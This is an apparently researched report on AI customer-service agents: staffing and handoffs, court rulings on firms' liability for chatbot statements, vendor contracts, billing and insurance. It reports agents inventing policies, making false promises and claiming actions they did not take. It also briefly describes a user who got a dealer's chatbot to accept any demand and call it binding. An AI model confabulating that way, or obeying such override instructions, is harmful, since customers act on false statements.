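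The original figure looks doubtful. At six minutes each, 2,000 calls a week take 200 hours, roughly the work of seven or eight people after breaks and training. To justify 45 jobs, the calls would have to average more than half an hour, or the bank must have expected other savings.

Other firms made large cuts and kept them. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in September 2025 that the company had used its own agents to cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and had moved some people into other jobs. Salesforce sells those agents, so it has an interest in reporting success, and a headcount doesn't show whether customers got good answers. The firms' results may differ because they receive different kinds of questions, or because their agents had taken over different amounts of the work before the cuts.

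A firm can also keep its staff and use the time an agent frees. Dada and colleagues modeled a firm that chooses its staffing, its chatbot and how long staff keep trying before they pass a customer to an expert. In some of their examples, adding a chatbot left the number of staff unchanged, and the best policy had staff spend longer with each customer. The result depends on the wages and training costs they assumed, but it suggests a firm should decide what staff will do with the extra time before it decides how many to keep.

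It is safer to let the agent take the calls first, measure what still reaches staff over several months, including a busy season and at least one bad day, and then let normal turnover shrink the team. If 60% of staff leave each year, a team of 67 that stops hiring falls to about 27 in a year without redundancies. The firm can start hiring again if the handoff rate stops falling, which is much easier than rehiring people it has dismissed.

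### Specialists or mixed roles

A deployer has to choose between a dedicated handoff team and a team that also handles other work. Wang and colleagues discuss this choice but did not test it, because every supervising worker in their experiment had a mixed role. They expect specialists to notice trouble sooner and step in more willingly, but also to lose touch with ordinary customer problems and wear out from a steady stream of frustrated people. Mixed roles had a benefit on Taobao, where the supervisors' other chats improved slightly, but workers with other chats open may step in too late.

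Mixed roles do better in the queue calculation. Suppose 12 hours of handoff work arrive each hour, along with 24 hours of work from calls that never go to the agent, such as mortgage applications. Separate teams need 16 and 29 people, or 45 in total, while one team that can do both needs 42. If the handoff rate rises from 20% to 28%, the separate handoff team falls behind for as long as the rise lasts, while the combined team can still just keep up. The saving disappears if staff need so much training to do both jobs that they do each more slowly.

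Mixed roles suit a firm whose handoffs are mostly technical, because those customers are usually willing to wait for someone who has other work. Specialists make more sense for fraud, bereavement or threats of self-harm, where a late or clumsy response is far worse than a few minutes of idle staff time. The firm could rotate people through the specialist team for a few weeks at a time to limit the strain and give more staff experience with the hardest conversations. Drive-thru crews already work in mixed roles, since the person who cuts in on an order is usually also packing food or taking payment, but the lane and the kitchen tend to get busy at the same time.

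## Is a firm bound by what its agent says?

A firm is probably legally responsible for a false statement by its own customer-service agent if the statement sounded plausible and a customer acted on it. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have both rejected the defence that the agent was responsible for itself. But the Canadian ruling comes from a small-claims body, and the German one can still be appealed. A Chinese court also found that a general-purpose chatbot's promise did not bind the company behind it. No American court seems to have decided a similar case, according to *The emerging common law of chatbots*, a June 2026 note by the law firm DLA Piper.

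### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the chatbot's answer that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that the airline accepts no claims after travel.

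Moffatt paid full price for a flight to Toronto that day and for a return flight on 16 November, then applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. Air Canada refused, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. The tribunal treated it as a case of negligent misrepresentation, which makes a party liable for a false statement made without reasonable care if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

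| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline's own policy page contradicted it |
| Air Canada made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | Customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong |
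| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

Air Canada also argued, without giving reasons, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

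The negligence finding rests on very little evidence. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal had no evidence of testing or monitoring to weigh. A firm that could show it had checked its agent's answers about refunds every week would at least have an argument against negligence.

The tribunal based the damages on a reduced fare of $380 per flight, because an airline employee had quoted that figure to Moffatt and the airline offered no other. With taxes and charges, the two flights should have cost $979.48. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, or $812.02 in all (in Canadian dollars). The damages seem to be $10 too low, because the tribunal put the price Moffatt paid at $1,630.36, but the two tickets add up to $1,640.36.

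The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, and this was a small case. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and there was no oral hearing. The airline relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a contract term can protect a firm from its agent's mistakes.

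### Two chances for staff to put it right

Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on 11 November to ask how large the discount would be, and the employee quoted about $380 for each flight. There was no evidence that they discussed whether Moffatt could claim the fare after travelling. The employee may well have known the rule, but had no reason to think Moffatt misunderstood it. A record of what the chatbot had told Moffatt would have shown the employee the misunderstanding, and Moffatt could then have asked for the reduced fare before flying.

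The other chance came in February 2023, when Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't honour the statement. It later told the tribunal it had provided a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

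The conversation reached a person who recognised the mistake, but Air Canada still didn't pay the claim. Paying it in February 2023 would have cost the airline less than the tribunal's order did a year later, even before counting staff time and publicity. A deployer can avoid this by letting staff honour any plausible statement by the agent, up to a set amount, without asking a manager.

### Three legal routes

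A customer can rely on the law of misstatement, on contract, or on rules against unfair commercial practices, and the choice affects what the customer can recover. Suppose an agent tells a customer buying a $500 phone that they will get a $100 rebate, but no rebate exists. The phone costs $500 everywhere else.

A misstatement claim compensates the customer for what they lost by believing the agent. The Civil Resolution Tribunal described the usual measure as the difference between the price paid and the market value. If an agent wrongly promises a $100 rebate on a $500 phone that is worth $500, that difference is zero. In contract, the customer can claim the $100 if the rebate was a term of the sale. Under the EU's unfair-practice rules, a regulator or consumer association can make the firm stop, even if nobody has lost money. Since 2022, EU countries have also had to give individual consumers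 a remedy, such as compensation or a price reduction.

| Route | What the claimant has to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Misstatement | Carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss | Money to cover the loss |
| Contract | A reasonable person would take the statement as the firm's promise | The promised benefit or its value |
| Unfair commercial practice | The statement could mislead an average consumer into a decision | An order to stop, and sometimes compensation |

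Moffatt would probably have received about the same amount for breach of contract, because the reduced fare existed for people who applied in time. The two amounts differ more when the agent has invented the benefit.

Under contract law in common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, a promise generally binds only if the other side gives something in return. If an agent offers a goodwill voucher a week after the purchase, the customer may have given nothing for it, so the promise may not bind the firm. The customer has a stronger claim if they agreed to drop a complaint in exchange.

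### A German court treats the chatbot's answers as the firm's own

In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm issued the fullest judgment on a firm's own chatbot. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments and is run by two doctors. When asked three times about the doctors' specialist qualifications in April 2025, the chatbot on the company's website gave them a different specialist title each time and offered to book an appointment. Neither doctor had a specialist qualification, two of the three titles do not exist, and the website itself had never claimed that either doctor was a specialist.

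Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's acts. The court disagreed because the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could set limits on what it did. The judges relied on a 2021 case in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated documents from an automated contract generator as the acts of the firm offering it, even though no one at the firm had approved them individually.

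After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist. The court took these additions as proof that the company had controlled the chatbot all along and could easily have made them before launch. A firm should still fix its agent quickly. But the fix did not end the case, because Aesthetify had refused to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims reappeared.

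Two other defences failed. Aesthetify said that an outside developer had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's accurate web pages, but German competition law makes a firm answerable for its contractors. Whether the firm can recover the money from the vendor is a separate question. Aesthetify also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check its answers. The court found no basis for this, and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

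The court ordered the company to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. The company also had to pay the association €260 in costs, and no customer received anything. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

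DLA Piper reads the Canadian and German rulings together as a sign that courts may in effect hold firms strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. This reading fits the German case better than the Canadian one. The Hamm court held that because the false claims were the company's own, it did not matter whether the company could have foreseen them. It added that the company should have foreseen them anyway, because people considering cosmetic treatment are bound to ask about qualifications. In Moffatt, the Canadian case, the customer had to prove five things, including carelessness.

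Other German courts have reasoned the same way in cases where an AI system made false statements about someone. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, treated Google's AI-written search summaries as Google's own statements after they wrongly linked a publisher to scams. A Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on X, liable for a false claim about an association's funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). The claimants in these cases were not customers, so the rulings only indirectly support a customer's claim.

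California's AB 316, a statute enacted in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability or its share of the fault.

### When the agent makes a promise

Contract law already has rules for employees who promise more than they should. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer has permitted, and apparent authority to do what the employer's conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe is permitted. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on chatbots and agency law, applies this distinction to customer service, where an AI agent's instructions may forbid a discount that customers reasonably believe it can offer. A deployer that lets its agent issue small refunds has given customers a reason to believe the agent when it promises a larger one.

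Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that an AI system acting for a company should legally bind it, just as a person who signs contracts in the company's name does. Even if software cannot hold authority because it is not a legal person, a court can treat the agent as a tool through which the firm makes its own statements, as the Hamm court did.

The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against a user who sued over inaccurate information from a general-purpose AI app. In June 2025 the user asked the app about applying to a university, and it described a campus inaccurately. When the user objected, the app replied that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) if it was wrong. After the user produced the university's admissions information, the app acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou court. The user sued there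 for 9,999 yuan.

浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Chinese legal newspaper, gives the court's four reasons for holding that the promise did not bind the provider:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the provider's messenger, agent or representative.
- The provider had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own intentions.
- Social attitudes and business custom did not give the user good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
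- The provider had never indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the model produced.

The claim over the inaccurate information also failed. The court required proof of fault, and found that the provider had warned users and used standard techniques to improve accuracy. The user also offered no evidence of any loss. Neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an account by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, notes that the full judgment was not public.

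The court's reasoning is much weaker when applied to a shop's support agent. A shop installs its agent to tell customers about its prices and refunds, which looks a lot like using a tool to communicate its intentions. Customers' reliance on the agent is also more reasonable. In 人民日报海外版's *AI客服“转人工”难？* (2026), the lawyer Liao Huaixue said that users may reasonably rely on a customer-service AI if the company places it at its official service entrance, lets it look up information and confirm orders, and does not label it with a clear warning. Only the point about legal personality would apply unchanged, and it wouldn't help a shop whose agent counts as its own tool.

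Under a Chinese national standard that took effect on 1 September 2026, 人民日报海外版 reports, an agent may explain the rules, collect documents and open a ticket when a customer raises prices, discounts, refunds, compensation or contract changes. But a member of staff or a set procedure should give the final confirmation. The standard is voluntary, but Wu Yansong, who helped to draft it, told 法治日报's *《顾客联络服务 人工与智能客户服务协同要求》实施 AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026) that courts could still consult it as evidence of normal industry practice.

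Following the standard would make a good handoff trigger, but a refund limit in the software is not enough by itself, because it stops the agent from paying a refund but not from promising one. The deployer also needs a check on outgoing messages, such as one that holds back any reply confirming a refund that the payment system has not recorded.

### Obvious mistakes and manipulated agents

A firm can usually escape a contract if the customer knew that the price or promise was a mistake. Courts applied this rule to automated sales long before language models existed. In Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2005, a website offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and its software confirmed orders automatically. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The court held the contracts void because the buyers had known the price was wrong.

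The rule is harder to apply when software is on both sides. In Quoine v B2C2, decided by the same court in 2020, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led one trader's program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades the next day. No person had known about the trades as they happened, so the judges asked what the programmer had known or believed when writing the program. He had set the price as a fallback and had not expected to profit from anyone's mistake. The majority upheld the trades and found the exchange in breach of contract.

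Most support conversations are closer to the printer case, because a person is reading the agent's offer. The outcome then depends on whether that person realised the offer was a mistake. A 90-day period for claiming a reduced fare sounds like an ordinary airline policy, and Moffatt's actions were consistent with believing it. In December 2023 a man got the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in California to agree to a much less plausible offer, a new car for $1, after telling it to accept anything the customer said and to call each answer legally binding. The dealer did not sell him the car, and no court considered the matter.

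A case involving a British shop falls between these extremes. Its chatbot gave a customer 80% off an order of more than £8,000. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the discount code was not valid. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes this as one of the easier cases because of how the customer behaved.

Manipulation should also defeat a misstatement claim, since someone who coaxes an agent into a false answer has not reasonably relied on it. The unfair-practice rules are less settled. The Hamm court expressly left open whether a firm is liable for false statements that a user provokes with loaded questions. It found that the questions to Aesthetify's chatbot were neutral, although one of them asked which specialist title the doctors had, which assumes that they had one. A firm is therefore unlikely to escape liability just because a customer's wording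 was slightly careless.

Hard bargaining with an AI agent isn't manipulation. 人民日报's *被AI客服“答非所问”折磨？* (2026) describes a man selling a sound card for 1,000 yuan on a second-hand marketplace, whose AI system handled the sale and agreed to 400 yuan when a buyer haggled. The seller noticed only after the buyer had placed the order, and then closed the order. If the buyer had sued, the seller would have had trouble arguing that 400 yuan for a used sound card was an obvious mistake. A minimum price enforced by code would have avoided the problem.

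American law is slightly more lenient toward a mistaken firm, which can sometimes avoid being bound if the customer merely had reason to know of the mistake. But a party that knew it had limited information and went ahead anyway may have to bear the risk. A deployer that has measured and accepted its agent's error rate could be in that position.

The firm needs the full conversation to use either defence, because a customer's screenshot may show the promise without the messages that led up to it. It should keep complete transcripts and the instructions the agent had at the time.

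### Do "may contain errors" notices help?

General warnings have helped companies that run general-purpose chatbots. The Hangzhou court gave weight to notices on the app's welcome page, in its user agreement and on the chat screen. It also expected providers to give an immediate, specific warning when a user has a major interest at stake. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes from the case that clear warnings are essential to a provider's defence.

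Warnings also played a part in an American case, in which the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports that a Georgia judge dismissed the suit in May 2025, finding neither negligence nor actual malice. The judge decided that a reasonable reader would not have treated the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it might be unreliable.

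The same warning probably would not protect a firm whose agent answers questions about the firm's own terms. The firm knows its refund policy and the customer does not, so the customer has no better source to consult. In Moffatt, the chatbot's answer linked to the correct page, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another. LG München I held that a company is not excused for what its summary says just because readers can check it against the links. It also remarked that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

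None of these rulings concerned a support agent that displayed a prominent warning. The Munich court mentioned that Google's summary gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so a firm that does warn its customers may have some defence. But the Hamm court observed that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if customers generally distrusted such answers, and that point applies equally to a chatbot with a warning.

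The timing of a disclaimer matters in contract law. In Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking (1971), a driver took a ticket from a machine at the entrance to a car park, and the ticket referred to conditions posted inside. The English Court of Appeal held that those conditions did not protect the car park from liability for his injuries, because they were introduced after the contract had been made. By the same logic, a notice in an order confirmation email does little to protect a firm from what its agent said beforehand. On the phone or at a drive-thru, the firm would have to give its warning aloud before the customer orders.

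A firm could instead state in its terms that the agent's promises are not binding. In the EU, such a term may be invalid. The 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts lists terms that limit a seller's duty to respect its agents' commitments among those that may be unfair. No court seems to have decided whether software counts as an agent for this purpose, but a firm would be taking a risk by assuming that it doesn't.

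A specific notice is more likely to protect the firm than a general one. Suppose the agent says, before discussing a refund, "I can't approve refunds, but I can send your request to a colleague, who will confirm it by email today." The customer then knows which statements are not final, so relying on a later promise is less reasonable and the agent has less apparent authority. The notice works only if the agent sticks to it, because a customer who next reads "your refund is approved" could fairly think that a colleague has approved it. The firm also has to make the handoff it has announced.

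### Disputes that never reach a court

Most false statements by AI agents end in an apology, a refund or nothing. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that logging in on one machine logged them out on another. When one of them emailed customer support, an agent signing itself "Sam" replied that this was expected under a policy allowing one device per subscription, but no such policy existed. The user posted the reply online, and others said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and explained that an AI support bot had written the reply. He said the company had refunded the user and would label AI replies to support emails.

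PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* calls this kind of answer a confabulation, meaning that the system fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. When the answer comes through the company's own support channel, it looks just like a real policy. Someone who cancels a subscription over a false rule loses very little, so few Cursor users could have won much under any of the three legal routes, but the company still lost customers. Passing the first email to a person would probably have prevented this, because the complaint described a new fault that no existing policy covered.

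Disputes like this have become a recognised type of complaint in China. CCPIT's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) reports that the China Consumers Association handled 985,928 complaints of all kinds in the first half of 2026. 法治日报 reports that the association singled out firms that refused to honour their agents' clear statements about fees, discounts or after-sales terms, arguing that AI answers do not represent the company.

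In some of these cases, the dispute arises at the handoff. A platform fined a delivery rider 50 yuan, and when he appealed through its support channel, the agent agreed to refund the fine. A member of staff then took over and told him that the agent's replies were for reference only. Wu told 人民日报 that firms cannot refuse to keep a promise simply because AI made it, though this is his own view and not the text of the standard. The rider is unlikely to sue over 50 yuan, so a firm can keep disowning small promises without a court ruling against it. Customers will learn to ignore the agent and ask for a person straight away.

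False refusals are even less likely to be discovered. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that the refund period has ended, it has also made a misleading statement, but the customer has no promise to enforce and may never discover the mistake. The firm has to find these errors itself, by including refused requests when it samples the agent's conversations for review, and then contact the customers who were wrongly turned away.

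## How is the loss divided between firm, vendor and insurer?

The firm that deploys the agent usually bears nearly all of the loss. Standard contracts leave the cost of the agent's false statements with that firm, some insurers are starting to exclude harm from AI, and the new policies for chatbot errors pay only in some circumstances.

Suppose a hotel chain's AI agent tells a customer that a non-refundable $600 booking can be cancelled free of charge. The customer cancels, and the chain refuses the refund at first but later pays because it would probably lose in court. The chain bought the agent from a customer-service vendor, whose software runs on another company's model. The chain can try to recover the $600 from the vendor, the model supplier or its own insurer.

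### What the contracts promise

Intercom's *Additional Product Terms* warn that output from Fin, its support agent, may contain material inaccuracies, and that deployers should not rely on it without checking it, for example by having a person review it. Deployers can hardly do this in a live chat, because the customer reads the answer before any employee does. Intercom also "provides no indemnities with respect to Output", meaning that it will not cover a deployer's losses from a wrong answer. The *Product Specific Terms* of Helpshift, another customer-service vendor, contain an almost identical warning.

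Intercom's terms can make the deployer pay for Intercom's losses. They class the agent's answers as "Customer Data", where the customer is the deployer. Under the *Terms of Service* (2025), the deployer is solely responsible for the accuracy of that data and must indemnify Intercom against third-party claims over it. If the hotel guest sued Intercom, the hotel chain would apparently have to pay. Most liability on either side is capped at the previous 12 months' fees, but this indemnity is uncapped.

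Model suppliers use similar terms. The table compares Intercom's terms with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*. The buyer of a model may be the deployer or a vendor that builds on the model.

| | Intercom | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty that answers are accurate | None | None | None |
| Who must check the answers | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer |
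| Claims the seller covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the buyer covers | Those over its data, including the agent's answers | Those over its inputs and data, or over breaches of usage rules | Those over its own applications and content |
| Cap on most other liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

None of these terms requires the deployer to keep a person available to customers, although the suppliers' separate usage policies can add rules for particular uses. Anthropic leaves the deployer to decide where human review is appropriate, but requires it to tell users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. That notice is little use to a hotel guest, who can check a cancellation rule only by asking the hotel. A deployer could display the notice, comply fully with its contract and still owe the guest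 $600.

The disclaimers usually defeat the claim before the cap matters. Suppose the chain pays Intercom $2,000 a month and the agent makes the same false promise to 300 guests, at a cost of $180,000. Even if the chain could prove a breach of contract, the cap would limit its recovery to $24,000. But Intercom warrants only that the service will work substantially as its documentation describes, and the remedy is a repair or a refund of unused fees.

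The deployer also bears the cost of an outage. Intercom excludes its AI products from its service-level agreement, so a deployer that needs four times its usual staff for an afternoon has no uptime guarantee on which to base a claim.

A large deployer may negotiate better terms than these published ones, and courts in some countries may refuse to enforce some of the clauses. But a small firm that accepts the terms as published will probably have to bear the loss.

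### Paying by the resolved conversation

The hotel chain may also owe the vendor a fee for the conversation that went wrong. Many vendors charge only when the agent resolves a conversation. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution, according to Sher's billing guide, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help, with a cut-off of 24 hours of silence according to Fin's help page. If the agent wrongly tells a guest that the cancellation is free and the guest replies "thanks", the conversation is therefore billable. Intercom cancels the charge if the guest comes back to the same conversation, but presumably not if the guest phones the front desk.

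Zendesk, another vendor, changed its rules in May 2026 to exclude some of these cases. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model evaluates whether the agent solved the problem. Conversations it classifies as unsolved don't count against the deployer's allowance.

| How the conversation ends | Intercom | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a person and gets one | Free | Free |
| Agent hands over under a procedure the deployer set up | $0.99 | Free |
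| Customer leaves, still frustrated, without asking for more | $0.99 | Free if the model notices |
| Customer leaves believing a false answer | $0.99 | Probably counts as resolved |

Zendesk's check is unlikely to catch the hotel's mistake, because the model receives only the text, and a confident agent easily misled the judge models in Advani's tests.

Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues that this kind of pricing aligns the vendor's incentives with the deployer's, because the vendor earns money only when its agent completes a task. In most cases Sierra doesn't charge for an escalated conversation. The argument holds when the agent can finish the conversation correctly, but not when that is in doubt, because the deployer may then want a handoff, from which the vendor usually earns nothing.

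The cost rule for handoffs shows how the deployer's and vendor's interests conflict. In the earlier delivery-date example, a $4 handoff gave a cut-off of 13%. If handing over also saves the deployer a $0.99 fee, the net cost falls to $3.01 and the cut-off to about 10.5%. The vendor loses $0.99 on every handoff, including the ones the customer needs, so it would prefer the agent to keep any conversation in which the customer might leave quietly.

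This temptation has limits, because deployers can write their own handoff rules and a vendor whose agent keeps giving wrong answers will lose customers. The size of the effect is unknown, since nobody seems to have published a comparison of handoff rates under different pricing models. But some billing rules do favour keeping the conversation with the agent. According to Sher, if a customer asks for a person, the agent asks for more details first and the customer gives up, Intercom may still bill the conversation as resolved. The deployer also pays if a worker steps in after the agent has answered and the customer has not asked for more help, so it does not avoid the fee through the kind of early takeover that seemed to work better on Taobao.

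Since March, Intercom has charged for handoffs that the deployer builds into a procedure, so it no longer loses its fee on every handoff. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that some tasks, such as billing disputes, need a person's confirmation even when the agent has done most of the work. Intercom still charges nothing when the agent hands over because of a general rule, a request for a person or signs of frustration. The same handoff can therefore cost the deployer $0.99 or nothing, depending on whether the instruction is in a procedure or a general rule.

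A deployer with enough bargaining power could pay the vendor the same fee for a correct handoff as for a correct resolution, and charge it a penalty for each wrong answer that an audit finds. If the audit covers 5% of conversations, the penalty has to be about $20 per wrong answer found just to cancel the fees that the vendor earned on all its wrong answers.

### Franchise chains

In a franchise chain, the company that chooses the AI agent often doesn't pay for the agent's errors. Independent owners run about 95% of McDonald's restaurants, for example. Franchise agreements commonly require the owner to use the systems the brand specifies, pay the brand a percentage of sales and cover claims from running the restaurant. If the brand signed the contract with the vendor, the owner may have no contract claim against the vendor.

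The percentage of sales matters because an agent can raise both sales and errors. Suppose that over 1,000 orders, an agent sells $300 of extra items by suggesting one every time, but gets 50 more orders wrong than the crew would. Each wrong order costs $5 in food and time, or $250 in total, while the brand's 5% share of the extra sales is $15.

| | Brand | Restaurant owner |
|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | +$15 | +$285 |
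| Ingredients for the extra items | $0 | −$100 |
| Wrong orders | $0 | −$250 |
| Result | +$15 | −$65 |

Together they are $50 worse off, but the brand's accounts show a gain. The example leaves out saved labour, which could turn the owner's loss into a profit, and lost customers, which would eventually cost the brand money too. A brand could correct the incentive by crediting owners for each order the agent got wrong, which would also give the brand a reason to count those orders.

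The owner controls some causes of error, such as a broken microphone or a crew that ignores the headset. Full compensation would give the owner less reason to fix them.

### What insurance covers

Insurers are starting to exclude AI mistakes from ordinary business policies, which until recently might have covered them because they did not mention them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them. One removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from commercial general liability cover. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily injury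 and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

These exclusions would matter to a restaurant whose agent wrongly says that a sauce contains no peanuts. They make little difference to the hotel, because general liability policies do not normally cover a purely financial loss like a wrong refund. The hotel would instead rely on errors and omissions cover, which insures against mistakes in a firm's services. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for that cover and for directors' and fiduciary cover. It applies to any content or communication that the policyholder creates with AI, which seems to include every message from an AI support agent.

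It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. S&P Global reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, but in July a co-author of the ISO wording told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted it. Some insurers may prefer to cover the risk for a higher premium. A deployer therefore has to check its own policy at each renewal.

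Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI errors. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports that in May 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays legal fees and damages when a customer sues over an AI tool's poor performance. According to the Financial Times' *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, Armilla said its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss in the Moffatt case only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. An insurance broker told the newspaper that a general policy covering $5 million of losses might cap AI losses at $25,000.

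Under this condition, the policy covers an unexpected rise in errors, and the deployer bears the cost of the ordinary ones. If an agent handles 10,000 conversations a month and the insurer expects it to get 1% of them wrong, at $40 each, the deployer bears that $4,000. If a model update raises the rate to 4%, the policy could cover the extra $12,000. This division is sensible because a firm can budget for a steady loss. It also gives the deployer a reason to measure the agent's error rate before buying the policy, since it needs a baseline to show that the agent got worse.

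A policy that pays for lawsuits may also be of little use to a firm that settles complaints quickly. Liability insurers commonly refuse to reimburse payments a policyholder makes without their consent, and the damages in Moffatt were probably smaller than most deductibles. A firm that lets staff honour the agent's plausible promises will probably have to pay for them itself.

Some insurance for AI agents is tied to testing. Fortune (2025) reports that the start-up AIUC combines a safety standard, audits that try to make agents fail, and insurance priced according to how safe the system is. This insurance could cover an assistant that invents a company policy. In early 2026 the voice-AI vendor ElevenLabs announced insurance for its agents backed by AIUC's standard. *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents* (FinTech Global) reports that the certification involved more than 5,000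 simulated attacks and that the cover can extend to an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. Tests of a vendor's platform may reveal little about errors caused by one deployer's outdated refund page.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The revised EU Product Liability Directive gives injured people a claim that a vendor's contract with the deployer cannot remove. It expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Only individuals can claim, so a deployer cannot use the directive to recover its own losses.

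The directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data not used for work

It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the hotel guest who lost $600 has no claim under it, and neither would someone in Moffatt's position. A customer might have a claim if a telecom company's agent deleted the wrong account and destroyed their family photos.

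The peanut example is harder. The customer has suffered an injury, but under the directive's recitals, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A vendor could argue that a wrong answer about a sauce is also just information. The customer could reply that the software was defective because it produced the answer. Courts will have to decide between these arguments.

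Where the directive applies, the vendor cannot limit its liability to the injured person by contract. The vendor and deployer can still agree which of them ultimately pays, so an uncapped indemnity like Intercom's might pass the cost back to the deployer.

### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to spend money on prevention as long as each dollar saves more than a dollar of loss. If somebody else pays for the accident, that party may never take the cheap precaution. In principle the parties can reach the same result by bargaining, but few small deployers bargain over standard terms.

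The deployer should be responsible for errors in the knowledge base, the documents from which the agent answers. For example, a hotel employee who changes the cancellation rule can update the agent's copy in ten minutes, while a vendor would have to track the policies of every client. Intercom's guide for legal teams makes the deployer responsible for supplying the content, instructions and triggers, and for testing them before launch.

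Errors in the model or the vendor's software around it are usually cheaper for the vendor to prevent than for its clients. Suppose the agent tells customers it has made changes when it has not, and checking each reply against the system's log would prevent this. If the check costs $200,000 to build, a vendor with 7,000 clients, about the number of teams Intercom reports for Fin, would spend about $29 per client. If each client built its own for $5,000, the total would be $35 million. Most deployers couldn't change the model at all.

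The deployer knows what a wrong cancellation costs, so it should choose the refund limit and the level of doubt that trigger a handoff to staff. The vendor writes the software that has to detect when these triggers are met. If the deployer set a trigger and it didn't fire, the vendor could have prevented the loss at lower cost than the deployer.

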